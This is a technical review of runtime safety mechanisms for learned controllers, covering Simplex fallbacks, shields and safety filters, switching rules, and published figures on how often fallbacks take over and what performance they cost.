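# Performance costs of runtime shields and Simplex fallbacks for learned controllers

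## What are shields and Simplex fallbacks, and in what ways can they cost?

Runtime shields and Simplex fallbacks are safety mechanisms for machines whose control software nobody has verified. They leave that software in charge most of the time, but check each command before the machine carries it out and step in when a command would lead to danger. Engineers call the general practice runtime assurance. It can slow the machine's work, cause detours, and require extra computing or a good deal of preparation.

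A controller is the program that steers a machine. It reads the machine's state from sensors, computes a command, sends it to the motors or valves, and repeats this after a fixed time step. In a learned controller, a machine-learned component, usually a neural network, computes the command. Developers often train such networks by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and is adjusted by an algorithm to collect more reward. The total reward of a run is called the return. Most work discounts later rewards, making the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

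A learned controller with a high average return can still take a disastrous action in a state it rarely reached in training. A formal proof could in principle rule this out, but Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues regard such proofs as infeasible for controllers this complex (*Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*). Runtime assurance avoids the problem by proving properties of a simpler component instead.

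### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex architecture has three parts: the untrusted controller, a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them at every step. The verification holds only if the fallback starts from a state in which it can still keep the system safe. These states form the recoverable region. For example, a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not crashed yet, but it cannot brake in time (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

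*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region exactly. Here f(s, a) is the state that follows when the machine carries out action a in state s, and β(s) is the fallback's action in state s. The recoverable region is the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and that the fallback never leaves, so if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is too. The decision module must switch to the fallback whenever the proposed action a would put f(s, a) outside R. It may also switch at other times, and a cautious design often does.

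The idea predates the current interest in neural networks. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted a way to try out new control software in a running plant. They describe a line manager who refused to install a process that a research department had found to give better yield and quality. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production completely. The usual protection at the time was to have several computers vote on each output, which did not help with upgrades. The old software outvoted any improvement until engineers had upgraded a majority of the computers, and at that point a bug would bring down the system.

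Simplex evaluated new software by the state of the plant, so the new controller's output did not have to match the old one's. In the demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, and audience members could rewrite the running control software and insert any bug. Sha and colleagues reported that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the same architecture to a vapour-deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

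Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting method but not a fast one. They run the fast program under a timer and check whether its output is in order. If the output is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the data instead. The system always sorts correctly, but the check adds a little time to every run, and when the fast program fails, the system also spends time waiting for it and then running the slow one.

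Sha's other example was the Boeing 777. Its main control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft was to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller could stabilise while the main software was in control. That limit applies on every flight, even if the secondary controller never takes over.

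In the original Simplex, control passed to the fallback after a dangerous command (forward switching), and the untrusted controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues added an automatic return to the untrusted controller (reverse switching).

### Shields and safety filters

A shield needs no separate fallback controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute it from a safety rule and a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. The rule is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always picks the worst response that the model permits. It finds the states from which some choice of actions can avoid a violation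 forever, and the shield permits exactly the actions that keep the system within those states. This set corresponds to the recoverable region, but it includes every state from which there is any safe way to continue, not only those from which a particular fallback would stay safe.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for three seconds to limit wear. The game for this tank has 602 states. The shield for this tank forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100. It blocks the action even though some water would often flow out and the tank would not overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given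 its model. It blocks an action if any environment that fits the model could turn that action into a violation, so a shield built from a vaguer model blocks more actions.

Designers can place a shield before or after the learned controller. A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the controller choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe, which also works for an already trained controller without retraining. In the basic construction, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance without regard to the task. If the controller ranks the actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

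Safety filters suit machines whose commands are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle or a thrust. The learned controller proposes a command u′, and the filter sends the machine the command u that minimises ‖u − u′‖², the squared size of the change, among all commands that satisfy the safety constraints. A Simplex fallback might brake a car at full force, while a filter brakes only as much as the constraints require. Hobbs and colleagues note that this gentler intervention generally needs more computing power, because the filter must solve a small optimisation problem at each step.

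The names for these controllers vary a good deal between papers. Phan and colleagues call the fallback the "baseline controller", but Hobbs and colleagues list that term among the names for the untrusted controller.

### A worked example: the rover

Phan and colleagues tested their design on a simulated rover that drives to a target through a field of 12 round obstacles. The rover is a disc with a radius of 0.1 m and 32 distance sensors. It has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and maximum braking of 1.6 m/s², and its controller issues a command every 0.1 s. The fallback brakes the rover to a halt, turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives it off slowly enough, or far enough from obstacles, to remain recoverable. The rover has to be able to stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, plus 0.01 m to allow for parts of an obstacle that protrude between two sensor beams.

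The rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v with braking deceleration a, which is 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 m at top speed. The fallback must therefore act before the clearance drops below 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 m. At half the speed, the braking distance falls to 0.05 m, and a clearance of 0.26 m is enough. The decision module simulates the proposed command one time step ahead and switches to the fallback if the resulting clearance would be too small. A rover heading straight for an obstacle at top speed covers 0.08 m per step, so the module switches at a clearance between 0.41 m and 0.49 m.

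The learned controller regains control at a greater distance than the one at which the fallback takes over, because the two controllers would otherwise alternate every few steps. For the return distance, Phan and colleagues always assume the braking distance for top speed and add the 0.4 m that the rover covers in five steps at that speed. The learned controller therefore regains control only at a clearance of 0.81 m. Between the two distances, the fallback keeps control even where the learned controller might drive safely.

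Now suppose that the brake is half as strong.

| Maximum braking | Braking distance at top speed | Fallback must act before clearance drops below | Control returns at | Narrowest gap at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s² | 0.20 m | 0.41 m | 0.81 m | 1.02 m |
| 0.8 m/s² | 0.40 m | 0.61 m | 1.01 m | 1.42 m |

The last column adds the rover's 0.2 m width to the minimum clearance on both sides, because the rule uses the smallest sensor reading in any direction. With the weaker brake, the rover has to slow down for gaps it could otherwise take at full speed. The learned controller is the same in both rows, but a weaker fallback restricts it more, however good it is.

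### Five costs

The intervention rate is the share of decisions in which the protection overrides the proposed action. Researchers also report interventions per run or per flight hour, and these figures do not convert easily. If each step independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an override, 39% of 500-step runs would have at least one. In practice, overrides cluster around obstacles and other hard places, so the share of runs affected can be much lower. Phan and colleagues report a rate per run, with the fallback taking over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs. The rate also depends on the learned controller, because one that proposes unsafe actions more often triggers more overrides from the same shield. Hobbs and colleagues therefore compare protection designs using the same untrusted controller.

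The fallback share is the time under the fallback divided by the total operating time. For a shield that replaces single actions at equal time steps, it equals the intervention rate. For a Simplex system, it can be far higher than the intervention rate, because one rejected command starts a whole manoeuvre. The rover needs half a second, or five time steps, just to brake from top speed, and then it has to turn and drive clear. A safety filter may change many commands very slightly, so the size of the change, ‖u − u′‖, is more informative than a count of interventions. None of these measures shows whether an intervention was necessary. Needless interventions reduce permissiveness, which is how much of the learned controller's safe behaviour the protection leaves unchanged.

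The loss of return is the average return without protection minus the average return with it, on the same task and from the same starting states. Papers often report it as a percentage of the unprotected return, but the percentage is meaningless when returns are negative or close to zero. This can easily happen with the rover, because its reward on an ordinary step is −1 minus 20 times its distance from the target, and it earns points only on arrival.

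The delay per decision is the time the protection adds between the sensor reading and the command by checking the proposed action and computing any replacement. It has to fit into the time step along with everything else, so the slowest case matters more than the average. Delay also increases the clearance needed. If the rover's command came 0.1 s late at top speed, it would need another 0.08 m. Designers can reduce the delay by computing the safe states in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this may become intractable for complex systems. The alternative is to simulate the fallback's manoeuvre during operation.

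The engineering cost covers the model, the safety rule and the fallback, and it has no standard formula. Computing time is a poor guide to it. Alshiekh and colleagues generated each of their grid-world and driving shields in 2 seconds or less, yet they name the need for a model of which actions are unsafe as the main downside of their method. For Simplex systems, Maderbacher and colleagues identify verifying the fallback as the usual bottleneck and observe that many papers assume a verified fallback. Verification tools also use conservative approximations, so the region they certify as safe is often smaller than the true safe region, and the system switches to the fallback more often than it needs to. However, Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change the learned controller, so its cost can be spread over many versions.

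### Whether crashes count

The loss of return depends heavily on how a study treats the crashes of the unprotected controller. Suppose that this controller earns G in a run that goes well, that it crashes with probability p, and that a crashed run scores −C. Its average is (1 − p)G − pC. Suppose further that the protection prevents every crash and takes L from every run, so that the protected controller earns G − L. The net cost of protection is the difference:

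L − p(G + C)

As an invented example, suppose a run without a crash scores 100 points, protection lowers that score by 5, and the unprotected controller crashes in 5% of runs. A study that drops the crashed runs reports a cost of 5 points. If a crashed run counts as zero, the net cost is zero. If it counts as −1,000, protection raises the average score by 50 points. The machine behaves identically in all three cases. Researchers choose the score for a crash when they write the reward, and the crash rate depends on how well they trained the controller. A better controller crashes less often, which moves the net cost towards 5 points.

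Published comparisons differ on this point. In the grid-world and driving tasks of Alshiekh and colleagues, an unshielded agent that crashed received a penalty, and in the driving task it also had to restart. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, but that result includes the benefit of the crashes the shield prevented, so it does not show that the shield left good runs undisturbed.

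Phan and colleagues used another convention when they compared two ways of training a pendulum controller. They ended each test run at the first unrecoverable action, before any crash and while a fallback could still have taken over. With one of their learning algorithms, the weaker method produced a controller that lasted 15 steps on average and earned 113 points. The stronger method's controller lasted 500 steps and earned 4,604 points, about 41 times as many. Per step, though, the two earned about 7.4 and 9.2 points, so most of the difference comes from the length of the runs.

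In some fields, a protected learned controller should be compared with the fallback alone, because using the learned controller unprotected is not a realistic option. Commercial aviation, as Hobbs and colleagues describe it, holds designers to strict safety requirements for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and designers cannot show that an unverified neural network meets them. A learned controller that loses a tenth of its return to a shield may still perform much better than the fallback.

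## How does the switching rule limit the learned controller?

Two systems with the same learned controller and fallback can differ widely in how often the fallback takes over if their decision modules use different switching rules. A rule can switch too late to prevent a crash, or so early that it overrides a learned controller that was doing no harm. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) use two very small examples in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* to show that common rules make one mistake or the other.

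### Two counterexamples

Under one common rule, the decision module predicts which states the system would reach if the untrusted controller kept running, and switches to the fallback only if any of those states is unsafe.

The counterexample to this lookahead rule is a system with three states: start, middle and crash. In the start state, the fallback keeps the system where it is, while the untrusted controller moves it to the middle state. From the middle state, both controllers lead to the crash. A one-step prediction from the start reaches only the middle state, so the decision module leaves the untrusted controller in charge. After that step, neither controller can prevent the crash. A longer prediction can fail in the same way. If there are ten states between the start and the crash, and neither controller can prevent the crash from any of them, a ten-step prediction still misses it.

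The usual remedy is to switch at the edge of the recoverable region instead. This rule is safe because, from any state in the region, either the module accepts an action that keeps the system there, or the fallback acts, which by definition also keeps the system there.

The second counterexample changes only the untrusted controller's behavior in the middle state, from which it now returns to the start. The fallback still crashes from the middle state, so the recoverable region contains only the start state and the rule never lets the untrusted controller act. If the untrusted controller were always in charge, the system would alternate between the start and middle states forever without crashing. If each step under the untrusted controller earns one point, the recoverable-region rule has a return of 0, while always using the untrusted controller has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 200 points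 for γ = 0.995.

However, the 200 points depend on the untrusted controller to avoid the crash, because only its action is safe in the middle state. If retraining changed that action, the same switching policy would lead to a crash. The recoverable-region rule forgoes the points but guarantees safety whatever the untrusted controller does. A shield with a correct model of both actions could keep the points, because it could allow the move to the middle state and then block the fatal action there, whichever controller proposed it.

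### Optimal switching

Miller and colleagues use optimisation to find a switching policy with the highest expected return among all those that never reach an unsafe state. The reward can be one point for each step under the untrusted controller, or it can measure something else, such as time spent in a target area.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return but does not respect a strict safety condition. Miller and colleagues therefore build the condition into the reward. Every step in an unsafe state scores

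−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

where r_max is the largest reward for a single step, n is the number of states, and no ordinary reward is negative. A run can earn at most r_max/(1 − γ) in total. A policy that looks only at the current state must reach an unsafe state within n steps if it reaches one at all, because a path that returns to an earlier state repeats itself forever. Discounting multiplies the penalty by more than γⁿ in that time, so the penalty still outweighs everything the run can earn. Unsafe runs thus have a negative return, and safe runs do not. If the best policy under the new reward has a return of zero or more, it is also the best safe policy. If its return is negative, no safe policy exists.

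For their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum length of a run, which was 150 or 400 steps. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485 points, compared with at most 200 points for an endless safe run. They then trained a neural network to do the switching. The theorem applies to the optimal policy, which training may not find. They tested the network after every round of training and chose the best-performing version among those that were safe in the tests. The decision module in this design is therefore also learned, and the evidence for its safety comes from testing.

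In the test scenarios, a follower has to stay close to a leader without hitting it. The untrusted controllers are conventional control laws, not neural networks, so the comparison is between switching rules. The trials compare the trained switching policy with ReachRTA, a cautious version of the lookahead rule. ReachRTA computes a set containing every state that the untrusted controller could reach within the prediction time, and switches if this set touches a forbidden state. The table gives the average share of time under the untrusted controller in 100 randomised trials per scenario.

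| Scenario | ReachRTA | Trained switching policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control on a straight road | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Vehicle in a plane | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| Vehicle in a plane, with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four followers, with an obstacle | 53.8% | 46.8% |

In the aircraft scenario, the untrusted controller flies behind and below the leader, and the fallback follows at the leader's altitude without accelerating. The trained policy cut the share of time spent in the fallback from 52% to 11%. The gain was smaller in three fixed versions of this scenario, where ReachRTA used the untrusted controller 65% to 66% of the time and the trained policy used it 86% to 89%. ReachRTA did better than the trained policy in two rows of the paper's results table, and Miller and colleagues conclude that training found a safe but suboptimal policy in those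 cases.

Neither method had a safety violation in the randomised trials, but zero violations in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% per run. The comparison also gives little evidence of how much performance is lost by switching at the edge of the recoverable region, because Miller and colleagues could compute that region only for cruise control. In the other four scenarios, ReachRTA checked for plainly unsafe states instead, as in the first counterexample. Even in cruise control, ReachRTA let the follower get too close in one of three fixed runs. The proof rules this out for a run that starts inside the region and follows the model, but Miller and colleagues do not say which condition failed.

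Using the untrusted controller more does not necessarily improve performance. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the follower for staying in a zone behind the leader, the trained policy for cruise control used the untrusted controller 5.6% of the time, down from 65.3%. In the aircraft scenario, the share fell from 89.0% to 59.5%. The average distance to the leader changed by less than 6% in both cases, so the fallback could evidently follow the leader just as well much of the time.

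### Precomputed and simulated safe sets

The decision module can check whether a state is recoverable by using a formula that engineers derived in advance or by simulating the fallback from the proposed next state. The choice affects how much freedom the learned controller has.

An example from Hobbs and colleagues shows how much a precomputed set can leave out. A mass on a spring has position x and speed v, both of which have to stay between −1 and 1, and the fallback gives it an acceleration of −x − v. A standard method certifies the states with

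1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v² ≤ 1

as safe. The left-hand side always falls under the fallback until the mass comes to rest at the centre, so the system cannot leave this ellipse. But the ellipse covers only 69% of the permitted square. Solving the equations of motion shows that the fallback keeps both limits from about 94% of the square. The exceptions are two corners where the mass is close to its limit and moving outwards quickly. A rule that uses the ellipse hands over needlessly in a quarter of the square.

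A simulation of the fallback can recover most of that quarter. The simulation has to be finite, so it must end in a smaller set that engineers already know to be safe, such as the ellipse in this example. For a car, this end set could be all positions where it is stopped away from traffic, and for an aircraft, circles that it can fly indefinitely. A longer simulation reaches the end set from more states, which leaves the learned controller more room, but it takes more computing at every step and predicts less accurately if the measurements are noisy or the model is slightly wrong. Designers may then have to add a safety buffer, which takes back some of that room. A larger precomputed end set allows a shorter simulation, so Hobbs and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary.

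The simulation is also easier to adapt to change. If an obstacle moves, the decision module only has to update the simulation, whereas a precomputed set may no longer be valid. For simple systems, though, an exact formula can exist, such as the braking distance v²/(2a) for a car. A simulation could not safely let the car get any closer to an obstacle before braking than this formula does.

### Full switch or minimal correction

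The full switch of a Simplex system and the smaller correction of a safety filter also differ in when they begin to intervene.

For example, suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². At distance d and speed v, it can still stop in time if v² ≤ 2d, so h = 2d − v² measures the remaining safety margin. The vehicle is moving at 1 m/s and receives a command every 0.1 s, and its learned controller always commands full acceleration. A Simplex system allows this as long as the vehicle could still stop in time after the next step, which requires a current distance of at least 0.71 m. At shorter distances, the fallback brakes with full force.

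A filter needs a constraint on the command. A common choice is that the margin may shrink only at a rate proportional to its size, dh/dt ≥ −αh, where the designer picks the constant α. For this vehicle with acceleration u, the constraint becomes

u ≤ αh/(2v) − 1

Finding the permitted u closest to the proposed command is then a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and constraints that are linear in u. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 1 m/s, the filter starts to reduce the acceleration at 2.5 m from the wall. At 2 m it allows 0.5 m/s², at 1 m it brakes at 0.5 m/s², and at 0.5 m it brakes fully. With α = 10 per second, it leaves the command unchanged until 0.7 m and then changes it abruptly.

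The correction is minimal only relative to the chosen constraint, and a cautious filter may intervene much earlier than a Simplex system would.

Full switching can also change the command abruptly. Hobbs and colleagues note that these jumps may wear out motors, interrupt onboard equipment and make a ride unpleasant. A separate threshold for switching back to the learned controller, as on the rover, makes the jumps less frequent. A filter avoids them but requires a model whose derivatives can be computed.

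### Black-Box Simplex

The switching rule in the original Simplex relies on a verified fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement. In their design, both controllers may produce unsafe commands, and the decision module always keeps a complete escape plan in store. Each time step works as follows:

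1. The untrusted controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback adds a sequence of further commands that should bring the system to safety afterwards.
3. The decision module checks the whole sequence, including the proposed command. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the module keeps the old sequence.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module removes that command. If only one command is left, the system repeats it for as long as necessary.

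A sequence is permanently safe if, under every disturbance the model permits, the system stays within its limits throughout the sequence and then forever while it repeats the last command. For example, a car's sequence could end with the car stopped at the side of the road. If a controller or the check takes too long, the system continues with the stored sequence. The untrusted controller regains control as soon as a new sequence passes the check.

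Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe command sequence. At each step, the module either keeps the stored sequence or replaces it with another that has passed the check. If the chosen sequence is permanently safe, the rest of it is still permanently safe from the new state after the first command runs, so the system has a permanently safe sequence at the next step too. The proof assumes a correct check, a correct model and a safe initial sequence, but nothing about the two controllers. Miller and colleagues class this design as safe only if all safe states are recoverable, but the proof does not need that condition.

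Safety alone would be easy to achieve, because a decision module that rejected every new sequence would also be safe. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about transparency. The system carries out every command of the untrusted controller if three conditions hold:

- Every command that the untrusted controller proposes is recoverable, meaning that a permanently safe sequence exists from the state it leads to.
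- The fallback always finds a permanently safe sequence that starts with the proposed command, if there is one.
- The decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

The last two conditions are hard to meet. In a simulation with mobile robots, Mehmood and colleagues accept a plan only if it ends with the robots leaving on straight paths that do not cross. This check rejects some safe plans, because two robots can pass the same point at different times without colliding. In their aircraft simulations, a plan has to end with all aircraft flying nearly level and moving apart for several seconds. The simulation's starting plan, in which every aircraft flies in clockwise circles forever, is safe but does not end that way. The switching rule can therefore take control from the learned controller even when that controller's command is harmless and the fallback has found a safe plan.

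In the aircraft simulations, F-16 fighters start evenly spaced around a large circle and fly towards the centre at 807 feet per second. The untrusted controller steers each aircraft straight to a point beyond the opposite side, which would make them collide in the middle. The fallback uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks recommend left or right turns for one pair of aircraft at a time, and Mehmood and colleagues adapted them to larger groups.

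One comparison used the same networks in two ways. In the original avoidance logic, a recommended turn directly overrides the untrusted controller. In Black-Box Simplex, the networks only provide the escape plan, and the untrusted controller stays in charge as long as a safe plan follows its next command. With four aircraft, both versions were safe. The original logic kept the aircraft at least 5,342 ft apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 ft of each other, against a required minimum of 1,500 ft. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft also stayed much closer to the untrusted controller's intended straight-line paths.

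This is good evidence that overriding at the first warning can cause large detours that safety does not require. Mehmood and colleagues report neither the extra distance flown nor the number of overrides, so the size of the saving is unclear. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the decision module used the 1,500 ft minimum and the original logic did not.

With three aircraft, the original logic interfered too little and let two of them pass within 175 ft of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 ft apart. With fifteen aircraft, the original logic led to a collision, and the smallest distance under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 ft. A margin of half a foot is possible only because the decision module used the same flight model as the simulation. On real aircraft, designers would have to allow for errors by keeping the aircraft further apart.

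The robot simulations show the value of reverse switching. In a test with 12 robots that had to cross a circle, the decision module rejected the proposed commands 10 times. All the robots still reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required 1.7. In another run with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues left the stored plan in charge after a rejection. The robots avoided each other, but the plan moved them out of the circle instead of to their targets.

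### Shields that allow some risk

In a random environment, a rule that requires complete safety can block almost every action. A classical shield, such as that of Alshiekh and colleagues, blocks an action if even the safest continuation carries some avoidable risk, however small. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that instead keep the probability of ever reaching a bad state below a set limit.

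Limiting the risk of each action separately does not limit the risk of the whole run, because small risks add up. A shield that limits the risk of the whole run has to account for the risks already taken and for what the controller would have done if random events had turned out differently.

Heck and colleagues prove that no such shield can both guarantee the limit in every environment and leave every acceptable controller alone. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter a left or a right room, each room offers a safe and a fatal action, and the permitted risk is 50%. A controller that chooses the fatal action only in the left room is acceptable, and so is one that chooses it only in the right room. A shield that leaves both controllers alone has to permit the fatal action in each room, because it observes only the room the robot has entered. A third controller can then choose the fatal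 action in both rooms and reach a bad state with certainty.

An optimistic shield handles this problem by calculating the risk as if the controller would act as safely as possible on all paths that the run did not take. It never interferes with an acceptable controller, but it can exceed the risk limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst on those paths. It stays within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed hardly anything that a classical shield would have blocked.

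Heck and colleagues also propose saturated shields, which are safe but would break the limit if they permitted the behaviour of any additional controller. In the two-room example, such a shield could permit the fatal action in either room, but not in both. To approach a saturated shield, they start with a classical shield and go through a record of what the controller proposed in each situation. They permit an additional action only if the worst controller that could then pass the shield would still respect the limit. The order matters because permitting one action early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful action later.

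The offline version of this method uses existing records, while the online version starts without any and updates the shield between runs. The online shield therefore blocks a new risky action at first and may permit it from the next run onwards. Updating within a run would be unsafe because, in the example, the shield could permit the fatal action in whichever room the robot entered.

The experiments covered a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device that must serve requests, and two drone delivery tasks. The results below give the expected share of a greedy controller's choices that each shield permitted during the first 50 steps. The greedy controller maximises reward and ignores safety, and the risk limit was 20% per run.

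| Environment | Risk without a shield | Permitted by classical shield | Permitted by online shield | Risk with online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 93.6% | 12.5% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 87.0% | 6.2% |
| Drone, small task | 24.0% | 20.7% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Drone, large task | 91.2% | 16.0% | 73.3% | 19.7% |

The offline shield permitted slightly more, between 65.6% and 96.8%. It used a million steps of the controller's behaviour, but in most cases it was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000.

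The classical shield kept the risk at zero in all four environments, so the more permissive online shield allows accidents that the classical one prevents. In the corridor, the greedy controller stayed within the risk limit without a shield, yet the classical shield blocked 98% of its choices. The online shield loses much of its advantage in permissiveness under stricter limits. At a limit of 5%, it permitted 2.0% of choices in the corridor, the same as the classical shield, and 25.4% in the small drone task.

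The online shield's benefit also depends on the controller. In the large drone task, the classical shield already permitted 98.7% of the choices of a timid controller, trained to prefer safe choices, so there was almost no room for improvement. In the small drone task, a controller that acted at random gained nothing from the online shield, as both shields permitted 72.2% of its choices. The online shield grants permissions for particular histories, which random behaviour seldom repeats. A version that ignores the history and considers only the current state permitted 81.2% of the random controller's choices. But for the greedy controller in the corridor, that version permitted only 73.5%, compared with 93.6% for the online shield.

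## How often does the fallback take over?

In published tests of learned controllers, the fallback took over in anywhere from 0% to more than 60% of runs. The rate depends mostly on how well the developers trained the controller and how hard they made the test. The safety margin and the rule for handing control back also affect it.

### Takeovers and retraining

The fallback took over in 456 of Phan and colleagues' 10,000 rover runs (4.6%). It controlled the rover for 70,974 steps in total, or about 156 steps (16 seconds) per affected run. That is about as long as an entire run took when the learned controller drove alone, with averages between 139 and 156 steps. One likely reason for the long takeovers is that the fallback's random heading may not lead towards the target, and the fallback starts again if it comes too close to another obstacle.

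In the same experiment, the fallback's frequency depends on what is counted. If an average run takes 140 steps, the 10,000 runs total 1.4 million steps. The fallback share is then about 5%, but a takeover begins only about once in 3,000 steps, assuming one per affected run.

The rover's neural network changed during the experiment, so the 4.6% does not describe any single controller. While the fallback was driving, the network kept proposing actions that the rover did not carry out. The system simulated each proposal for one step, scored it and used the result to retrain the network. A proposal that would have triggered a takeover scored −20,000 points. The system also added random noise to the proposals it learned from, to train the network on a wider range of actions.

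To measure the effect, Phan and colleagues tested fixed versions of the network from the same 1,000 starting states. They ended each run at the first action that would have triggered a takeover. For comparison, they continued the original training without a fallback.

| Version of the network | Runs that would trigger a takeover | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
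| After initial training | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| + 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| + 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| + 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 970 | 22 |
| + 71,000 updates of ordinary training | 108 | 668 | 224 |
| + 1 million updates of ordinary training | 108 | 814 | 78 |
| + 3 million updates of ordinary training | 78 | 879 | 43 |

Retraining cut the share of runs in which the fallback took over from 10% to 0.8%, while 3 million updates of ordinary training only reduced it to 7.8%. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to where the samples come from. Ordinary training starts from random positions, whereas retraining concentrates on states near the switching boundary, where the network makes its mistakes. The 12 obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the rate could be higher on another course.

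In the second study, an artificial pancreas delivers insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, and no controller can take back a dose, so the fallback switches off the pump. To check a proposed dose, the decision module simulates the patient with the pump off until glucose starts to rise again, and it rejects the dose if glucose would fall below 4 mmol/L before then.

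Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped training this controller early. On its own, it would have triggered a takeover in all 1,000 test runs. With the fallback and retraining in place, 250 of the first 400 runs (62.5%) had a takeover, and none of the following 9,600 did. The rate over all 10,000 runs is 2.5%, but this figure depends on how long the experiment ran. It would have been 0.25% if the experiment had continued to 100,000 runs without another takeover.

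The retraining method updates the network at every step under the fallback, so the 250 runs in which the fallback took over should have produced at least 250 updates. Phan and colleagues report only 61 and do not explain the difference.

For one under-trained inverted pendulum controller, the takeover rate depended on the stage of training. Before retraining, the controller would have triggered a takeover in 976 of 1,000 test runs (97.6%). During retraining, it triggered takeovers in 28 of 2,000 runs (1.4%), with only one in the second thousand. After retraining, it triggered none in 1,000 test runs.

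### Harder tests

A well-trained controller may never need the fallback in an ordinary test. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) simulated a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network had to keep the voltage of the solar panels' inverter within 3% of 480 volts. They trained a separate network for each of three configurations, and the fallback never took over in 100 ten-second runs of each.

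They then used an attack algorithm that makes small state changes likely to mislead the network. From 100,000 starting states in each configuration, the algorithm found 8, 6 and 5 states in which the network would break the voltage limit. The fallback took over in time in every case. These counts measure how often the attack succeeded, so they are little help in estimating how often the fallback takes over in ordinary operation.

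Equipment faults can also make a test harder. In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated car with a neural network that steers by camera. When a hazard appears, an autopilot takes over and can later return control to the network. Luo and colleagues ran the car 30 times on each of four tracks and counted these returns. Every return follows a takeover, so the count is a lower limit on the number of takeovers. With working cameras, the car averaged between 0.7 and 3.0 returns per run, depending on the track. When the centre camera became permanently blocked at a random time, the average rose on every track, to between 2.2 and 4.2.

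These figures come from a system without a safety proof. The decision module uses a neural network trained on earlier simulations to estimate the risk of a collision, and the autopilot is not a verified fallback. On one of the four tracks, the autopilot driving alone did not finish any of its 30 runs.

The fallback can also take over for reasons unrelated to the quality of the proposed action. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran a neural network on ordinary Linux and the fallback on a separate real-time operating system. Their monitor also checks whether the network's commands arrive on time, so that the fallback can take over if they are late. A slow computer could therefore raise the takeover rate even if the controller never proposes a dangerous action.

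### The safety margin

Switching to the fallback too early causes takeovers that safety does not require. To find out how early their system switched, Damare and colleagues replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage until it broke the limit.

Their switching rule uses a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state. The fallback can keep h from falling below zero if it takes over while h is still positive. The decision module predicts h one step ahead and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. It switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less, or if a measured quantity could cross its limit within one step.

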